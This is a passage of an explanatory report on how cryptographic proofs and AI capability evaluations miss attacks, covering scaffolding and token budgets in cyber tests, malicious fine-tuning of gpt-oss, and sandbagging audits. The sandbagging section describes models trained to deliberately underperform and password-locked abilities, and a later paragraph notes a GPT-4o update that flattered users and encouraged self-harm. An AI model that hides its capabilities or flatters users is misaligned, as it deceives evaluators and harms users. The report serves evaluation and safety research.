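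The exchanged values are points on an elliptic curve, and each point has two coordinates. Lindell's proof used a common simplification that treats each point as an element of an abstract group, a single object without parts. This hid a mismatch between the proof and real devices, which left the second coordinate out when computing the displayed number. Biham and Neumann exploited that mismatch in 2018. In Lindell's version, an altered point would have escaped notice only about once in a million attempts.

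Lindell was analysing an existing standard, so the proof didn't cause the flaw. The proof did give people an unjustified reason to stop worrying about that part of the protocol, though it's hard to know how many did.

Both sides can learn something from this case. A proof that treated the coordinates separately would have had to show that the owner notices a change in the second one, and it would have failed at that step. More detailed modelling would therefore probably have exposed the problem, as the defenders would expect. But devices could also have rejected the altered points by checking whether they lay on the right curve. HMQV lacked the same kind of safeguard, and adding it requires no proof.

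Koblitz and Menezes draw a narrower lesson, having warned before that proofs which ignore the particular structure of a group have a worse record than proofs with random oracles. A good hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to use, but a point on a curve has visible structure in its two coordinates.

### What the proofs do exclude

Goldreich mainly argues that designers can't rely on intuition, because an attacker deliberately creates conditions they did not expect. Protecting a system against a list of known attacks is therefore not enough. He concludes that designers should assume a limit on the attacker's computing power but nothing about its strategy.

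This is a good reason to want proofs, but it overlooks that a definition must also specify what the attacker can observe, and for this the designer has to rely on imagination again. Kocher's attack relied on observing timing and needed very little computing power. Goldreich blames such failures on the definition, not the proof. Barak likewise sees modelling as an inherent difficulty in cryptography. They are right about where the fault lies, but people who bought a vulnerable device are still exposed to the attack.

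Within the model, proofs can give useful numbers. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, describes his work with Bellare and Kilian on CBC-MAC, a way of using a block cipher to authenticate messages. If an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, and the cipher has n-bit blocks, then

(chance of a forgery) ≤ (advantage against the cipher) + 2m²q² / 2ⁿ.

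With AES and a billion messages of one kilobyte each, m is 64 and the last term is about 2⁻⁵⁵. The bound covers every method of forgery within the game, including methods nobody has invented. The theorem also requires all messages to have the same length. CBC-MAC is insecure when lengths vary, so an engineer who reads the theorem will know to look for another MAC in that case.

Rogaway acknowledges how far theory lagged behind practice. In 1997 he and his colleagues defined security for shared-key encryption purely in terms of secrecy, because they thought other tools should detect changes to messages. Users often assumed that encryption also detected changes, as did the designers of Kerberos, a widely used login system. Users also had trouble producing the random numbers the definition required, and they needed to authenticate message headers without encrypting them. Between 2000 and 2006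 he and others developed a definition that dealt with all three problems. It became the basis for the authenticated encryption that TLS 1.3 requires.

Koblitz and Menezes accept several of the benefits that defenders of provable security claim. Proofs make authors more precise, and they rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the assumptions and on whatever the model omits. A step that resists proof can also point to a real weakness, which is how the problem with short authentication tags in TLS came to light. They also pass on Brian Snow's warning that attackers can read the proofs too, and won't waste effort on attacks that a theorem has excluded.

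### Schemes without proofs

Systems designed without proofs have also failed, which weakens the case against provable security. In a talk titled *Is Theory of Crypto good for anything in Practice?* (2010), Damgård pointed to the failures of GSM mobile phone encryption, the old RSA padding and Wi-Fi encryption. He argued that in each case the designers had considered only the attacks they could think of.

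The GSM designers added error-correcting bits to the data before encrypting it, which made the encryption much easier to break. The usual security definitions would have helped, because they require encryption to stay secure even when the attacker chooses the messages, and therefore also when the data has predictable patterns. A proof for WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption standard, would have had to assume that RC4 remains secure under thousands of keys that share the same ending, and writing down this assumption might have led someone to check it.

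Rogaway tells a similar story about Kerberos. Its designers explained it in a play, in which a developer called Athena keeps improving the protocol until a friendly critic, Euripides, runs out of objections. Rogaway looked for a definition of what Kerberos was supposed to achieve and couldn't find one. He warned one of its leading figures that the protocol might be trivial to break even with good encryption. Cryptographers later analysed Kerberos using a model he and Bellare developed.

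Goldreich claims in a footnote that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. He may well be right, but he gives no figures, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. As Damgård acknowledges, some designs failed because their designers lacked expertise, and those designers probably couldn't have written a correct proof.

AES has no reduction to a well-studied hard problem either. People trust it because skilled cryptanalysts have tried to break it for a quarter of a century and, in attacks with a single key, have gained almost nothing over trying every key. This is the "old-fashioned cryptanalysis" that Koblitz and Menezes want the field to value more. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway's theorem extends that trust to CBC-MAC without requiring the same long effort to attack it, but the theorem covers only attackers who see nothing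 but messages and tags.

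## How much do AI capability scores change with scaffolding, tools and computing budget?

The bound for CBC-MAC in the previous section includes the number of messages an attacker sees, so anyone who thinks the assumed number is too low can recalculate with a higher one. AI evaluations have no such formula, so testers have to run a model again to learn what it can do with better tools or a larger budget. Several groups have now done this while keeping the model the same.

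### Two studies from 2024

CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024, included tasks in which a model had to find an input that would trigger a flaw in a small program. No model did well. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". But the test format added an unusual difficulty, because the model had to answer without running the program or writing out its reasoning.

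Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated some of the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave models up to 16 steps per attempt to browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and it automatically checked whether the attempt had worked. On the tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 when the best of ten attempts counted.

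Extra attempts alone explain little of this, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 after 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. But the tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, which scored 0.19 after 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 0.26 with Naptime, but its score rose to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt saying that it needed to find and exploit a vulnerability.

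Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, because much of that work is finding the right place to look in a large system. Meta's practical conclusion about the models of the time may therefore have been right, even though its scores badly understated what the models could do on these tests.

The same year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a much smaller effect from scaffolding. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 solved 5% of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had a second model pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes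 raised the score from 30% to 38%, but both figures had an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, and the difference was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It cautioned that it had tried only a limited set of techniques and could train the models further only through OpenAI's interface, without access to their parameters.

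In the study, METR allowed its agents 500,000 tokens per task, and they had stopped improving by that point. In 2026, newer models were still improving on security tasks at a hundred times that budget.

### What more tokens buy

In early 2026, AISI, the British government institute, and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that longer runs had rarely helped earlier models, which lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so testers saw little reason to pay for them. This seemed to change with the models of November 2025. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million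 to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. This can be written as

score at T tokens = score at T₀ tokens + g × log₂(T / T₀),

where g is the gain per doubling. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling. Going to 100 million tokens takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, so the score becomes

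30 + 5 × 3.32 ≈ 47%.

Another 17 points would require a billion tokens. The invented rate is close to the one in an AISI example, where a model's score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling of tokens. The straight line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%.

An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many attackers could afford that for a single target, but a tester has to pay for repeated attempts at many tasks. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per model. That is still modest, but budgets of a billion tokens could make it 20 times higher.

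Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this falls at first as the budget grows, because short attempts almost never succeed. It later rises because in most of the attempts still running, the model has already gone wrong. The low point is a reasonable guess at how much an attacker would spend if cost mattered. It is a less useful guide to the spending of a government that wants one particular target at any price.

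AISI cautioned that it had tested only security tasks and couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold. Its samples were also too small to estimate any success rate precisely.

### The gain depends on the task

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later extended the test to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added AISI's existing data from two sets of security tests, making seven benchmarks and 12 models in total. Only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were tested on all seven. They used one simple scaffold throughout. When a conversation became too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued, and it could submit up to 999 answers to the same task.

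For the five main benchmarks, they compared the budgets that other evaluations usually allow with their own much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
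| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models.

The gains in software are small because testers already allow so many tokens that most of the benefit comes before the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 article about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

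On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained practically nothing when their computing budget was raised to about 600 times the usual one. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program. A model that gives medical advice has no comparable way to check its answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers after its first raised its score by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when they didn't. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the task. People who try to break into a computer usually find out whether they succeeded, so a test that withholds this information from the model may understate its usefulness to them. With an open-ended research question, there may be nobody who knows the answer and could give such feedback.

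On HealthBench, the models benefited from more attempts but not from longer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten separate attempts, the proportion of tasks with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. This measure counts the best of the ten answers, which someone still has to recognise. The models often gave a good answer on this benchmark and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor could perhaps pick out the good answer when a patient might not, which is one reason an elicitation model needs to include the user's skill.

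McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they did not tailor the scaffold to any benchmark. They also warn that a flat curve may be caused by the setup. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens alone would not have helped them, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a different approach might have.

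### A larger budget or a newer model?

A score can also rise because the model has changed. AISI's two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which models practise attacks, allow a comparison of the two effects. The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and has 7.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The user needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement, only money for more tokens.

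GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The gain between the two models at the smaller budget was therefore about 8 steps, and raising the budget by up to ten times added about 6 more.

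On Cooling Tower, the decisive change was in the model. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, had become the first to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower with a budget of 100 million tokens. However, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that forms part of the range, so the failure revealed little about how it would have handled the industrial equipment.

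The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI attributed the change to the newer checkpoint and again described a budget of up to 100 million tokens, so a larger budget is an unlikely explanation. An April statement that "Claude Mythos Preview" could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date in May, even for someone using the same tools and number of tokens.

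The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. This is weaker evidence of improvement, because if the two were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time.

Neither range has anyone defending it, and the models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

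### Even the pace of progress depends on the budget

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of security task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to an estimated 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

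These estimates assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this low limit so that it could compare models over several years, and acknowledged that the resulting estimates understate what recent models can do. Without the limit, recent models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

In July, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that means 60% more doublings in the same period, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shrink to about 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because AISI calculated the 4.7 months from a different set of models. By comparison, leaving out any single model had changed the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

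Longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data on security and METR's on software, a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly affects the scores of older models, which would have failed those tasks anyway, but it greatly understates what newer models can do. For frontier models, the estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

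The 14-hour figure is probably rough, because in May the longest task in AISI's set took an estimated 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more. But Lyptus Research found a similar effect in its study of offensive security. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, measured at a 50% success rate, increased from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

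A low fixed token limit is still useful for comparing models on equal terms, but it's a poor guide to how quickly a well-funded attacker's options are growing. The trend at 50 million tokens is a better guide.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

Better results don't always require a larger budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Both figures come from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, whose *Results* lists the 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both that month, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports them.

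The two setups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, for about $19,000. On games that the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. The adapted setup was presumably cheaper because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things again.

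The setup also changed how much reasoning effort affected scores. In the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested. In the adapted setup, every effort setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, including the one with no reasoning requested. A tester who varied only the reasoning effort in the standard setup could easily have mistaken 62.7% for the model's limit.

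OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before. In July, it wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post concerned the same two settings, which keep the reasoning and condense the conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used a common setup without company-specific features to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

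That was sensible, because the two scores have different uses. The standard setup is better for comparing models under identical conditions. The adapted setup is more relevant to a claim that a model cannot do something, since OpenAI's customers can turn on these settings too. The choice of setup can also change which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup, according to Faisal. But in ARC Prize's list, which includes scores from adapted setups, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%.

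Mixing the two kinds of score makes progress look faster than it was. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points came from the newer model's gain on the standard setup (from 7.8% to 62.7%), and 37 came from switching that model to the adapted setup. The newer model was a very large improvement, but the change of setup accounted for about two fifths of the apparent jump.

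### When extra effort does nothing, or makes things worse

Larger budgets and more tool use don't always raise scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, calculated what finished runs would have scored if they had stopped at a lower budget. Success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, but extra spending and more tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on BOTS v1 at a lower cost than some of its competitors.

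Older models also tend to level off at smaller budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving before their successors did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score on The Last Ones within the tested budget, so a larger budget would probably have changed little. The same goes for METR's 2024 agents. But a tester can't assume that a new model will level off early, and can only find out by raising the budget until the score stops rising.

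AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

A scaffold can also lower the score. In METR's study, two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, performed noticeably worse than METR's own simplest one with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompts or tools can easily hurt performance. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among ten attempts, instead of using it all on one long attempt, helped on average but lowered the FrontierMath scores of three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Naptime didn't always help either. On a second category of Meta's tests, which involve crashing a program through a memory error, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 in a single attempt with the original prompt and 0.22 with Naptime. With 20 attempts, it scored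 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.58 with Naptime.

Those figures come from a corrected version of the tests, because a mistake in the original inflated scores. Some of the programs contained an ordinary check that was easy to fail, and failing it crashed the program, so a model could pass without finding the memory error. Glazunov and Brand noticed this when they reviewed the results. They removed the check and ran the tests again, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

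The flaw affected the measured benefit of elicitation as well as the scores. The correction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.04 points with one attempt, 0.18 with ten and 0.21 with twenty, because more attempts had given the model more chances to find the easy solution. Going from one attempt to twenty raised its score by 0.40 on the faulty version but by only 0.23 on the corrected one. The effect varied between models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only 0.02 with twenty attempts.

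## How much can further training raise a model above its measured capability?

The tests in the previous section mostly changed the prompts, tools or budget around a model and left its parameters alone. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can continue the training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, so anyone can do this. If a developer tests such a model only in its released form, the capability claim ignores further training, which is one of the main things people do with open-weight models.

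OpenAI tried to account for the effect of further training before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Their study is a good test case because they specified the attacker they had in mind.

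### The assumed attacker

This attacker understands machine learning and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They can collect specialised data on harmful subjects and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but they lack the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

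A seven-figure budget can come close to covering the cost of training a model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $9.5 million at a rental price of $4.50 an hour. That figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments, but the computing alone fits within seven figures, so the assumption that the attacker can't start from scratch depends heavily on their limited expertise.

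The study tested whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No single test measures that directly, so the researchers compared the trained gpt-oss's scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If it scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High too.

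### Biology: willingness and ability

Training raised the scores on many of the biology tests, most dramatically on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that jump in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser, so the jump does not measure how much biology the model learned. When a model refuses, a score of 0% is very weak evidence of what it could do for somebody who has removed the refusals.

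On tests where refusals mattered less, the trained model still had clear weaknesses. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure, and the model remained below the expert baseline of 54% even after training aimed at this skill. A newer test, TroubleshootingBench, uses procedures that were not available online, written down by biologists with PhDs who had used them. Every model scored below the model card's baseline of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

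The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a Chinese open-weight model) with a browser. In its wider assessment, which also included longer tasks and manual testing, SecureBio rated the trained model below o3 in reliability and depth.

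More test-time compute did not help much either. Scores on multiple-choice questions did not improve when several copies of the model answered each question and the most common answer was used.

### Cybersecurity: little change

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a program or system to find hidden text. The researchers excluded the professional-level challenges from training. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

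Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. Training had no refusals to remove, because the released model had never refused these tasks. The browser helped little, and the model didn't try it in 74% of attempts. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and it had already had extensive training in this kind of work. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and a scaffold that let the model choose among several possible next actions, but none added more than 4 points.

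If earlier training explains the small gain, models with less of it should improve more, and there is some evidence that they do. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning added between 5.8 and 9.7 points on three security tests to a small model that its developers had already trained on example answers. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 also found a much larger gain from OpenAI's own training than from METR's later improvements to the scaffold. These studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that others can improve a model more if its developer released it with little training for the task.

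### What 367 attempts would buy

OpenAI's main measure for these challenges was pass@12. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers often make more than k attempts and calculate how a random selection of k would have done. If c out of n attempts succeed,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no success.

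OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge. If only one attempt succeeds, a random selection of 12 includes it three quarters of the time, so the model scores 75% on that challenge by pass@12 and about 6% by pass@1. The overall score is the average across challenges.

An attacker could make far more than 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They fitted the measured scores to the formula

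pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(kᵅ),

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh try. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. To take invented numbers, a model with a 7% chance per attempt would reach 75% after about 20 independent attempts. With an α of 0.5, it would need about 365.

The researchers describe the estimate as naive. If the curve rests on 16 attempts per challenge, 367 is about 23 times as many as were measured. The formula also approaches 100% for any p above zero, so it assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If the model can never solve some of them, the true number could be much higher, or 75% could be unreachable.

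At the $10 per attempt that AISI paid for its long runs with other models, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, which the assumed attacker could afford. The risk of being noticed is a bigger obstacle. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts may be feasible for someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on their own computers, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live system.

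### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review its methods before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI adopted 9. METR lists 8 as implemented in its table, and it classed another as partly addressed. Some changes clearly improved the study. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI declined a reviewer's proposal to use a stronger scaffold in all the evaluations because it expected little further gain.

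METR considered one recommendation, to state clearly what would count as High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. It also asked METR to remove a passage comparing how the published paper and an earlier draft treated this subject, because it regards drafts as confidential. METR removed the passage and said that its conclusions had not changed.

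This is a serious gap because the argument depends on o3 being below High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and the model had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI published the attacker's resources but not the threshold, which corresponds to the winning condition in a security game. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how far below High o3 was, or whether one test decided the classification.

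METR also gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the result for others to build on. The study didn't cover this case because the start-up would have more resources than the assumed attacker. Such a release would be the AI equivalent of an out-of-model attack, even if the start-up had no bad intent.

As of early December 2026, no published result appears to have raised gpt-oss itself above the capability level OpenAI reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because few groups have both the means to repeat such a study and a reason to publish it, and anyone who succeeded for malicious purposes would be unlikely to announce it.

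### A gain of more than 40% for under $36

A much cheaper experiment produced a much larger gain. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on security challenges written for high school students. In a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges on average. With 8 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, its score rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%, or roughly 29 challenges instead of 21. The computing cost less than $36.

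But further training was not the main reason. Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use the budget, including more attempts, longer attempts and training the model on its own successful attempts. Having the model revise its instructions after each failure and try again worked best. Training improved results on challenges the model had not trained on, but it also made the model's attempts more alike, especially with longer training, so repeated attempts helped less.

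The headline figure also compares a baseline success rate for one attempt with an improved score that counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so some of the gain would have come from repetition alone. Counting any success is fair for an attacker who can retry without limit and can tell when they have succeeded, as with a copy of a program on their own machine, but not for someone attacking a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues treated these cases separately and found that the gains from a small budget were largest when the attacker could start again.

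How far a score can rise depends on what the first measurement already included. OpenAI's initial scores allowed for 12 attempts, so they already included much of the benefit of repetition. Its model was also newer and had already had more training, and the challenges were harder. These differences help explain why the $36 budget achieved far more than OpenAI's training, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars.

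Wei and colleagues also recommend raising the budget until the score stops rising, but their results show that this approach can miss gains from a change as simple as revising the prompt.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Neither study could check its result against the model's true limit, which is unknown. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability that a model is known to have. A password-locked model, for example, performs badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Testers who don't know the password then try to restore the original performance.

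In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tested ten models, some of which had been trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Further training recovered hidden abilities. The researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. The tasks all had clear right answers, and the sandbagging models all came from the same original model. With only ten models and one team, the researchers could not estimate how often the method would work in general.

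*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces password-locked models that resist better prompts and further training for longer than earlier ones did. Both methods easily recovered the hidden abilities of the earlier models, so success with them may show only that the lock was weak. The locking must also leave the ability intact, because otherwise testers would be trying to recover something that no longer exists.

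These experiments support using further training in capability tests, since it can reveal abilities a model already has. They don't show how much new knowledge or skill the training could add, which is the harder part of the question for gpt-oss.

### The route OpenAI did not test

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their attacker might have done better. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Their scaffolds were simple, offering little more than a browser or a command line, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. They also did no additional pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns much of its factual knowledge from an enormous amount of text.

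This last omission matters most in biology, because OpenAI had removed some hazardous material before pre-training and reduced the amount of other biological text, which an attacker might try to restore. To see how much the model had lost, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had apparently made little difference and restoring the text might not bring quick gains. This evidence is indirect, because the models may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology.

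More thorough filtering can have a larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of smaller language models. The models did poorly on tests of that knowledge but kept their general abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens intended to teach them the missing material. A low score is better evidence of what an attacker can achieve with such a model than a refusal is.

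Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, who both worked on that study, nevertheless caution in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), written with colleagues, that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model without the knowledge could still answer questions when given a relevant textbook or paper. The result also may not carry over to other kinds of model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked well in protein models but did not necessarily withstand further training.

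### Open weights cannot be recalled

These uncertainties would matter less if OpenAI could withdraw gpt-oss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers. After the release, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working, and their owners could share them.

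OpenAI can retest gpt-oss whenever somebody invents a better scaffold or training method. But if the new test shows that the model is dangerous, people who already have the weights can use the same method. A developer that hosts its model has a chance to restrict access before anyone uses it to cause harm. Releasing the weights removes that chance, so the developer's original claim has to hold against methods invented later.

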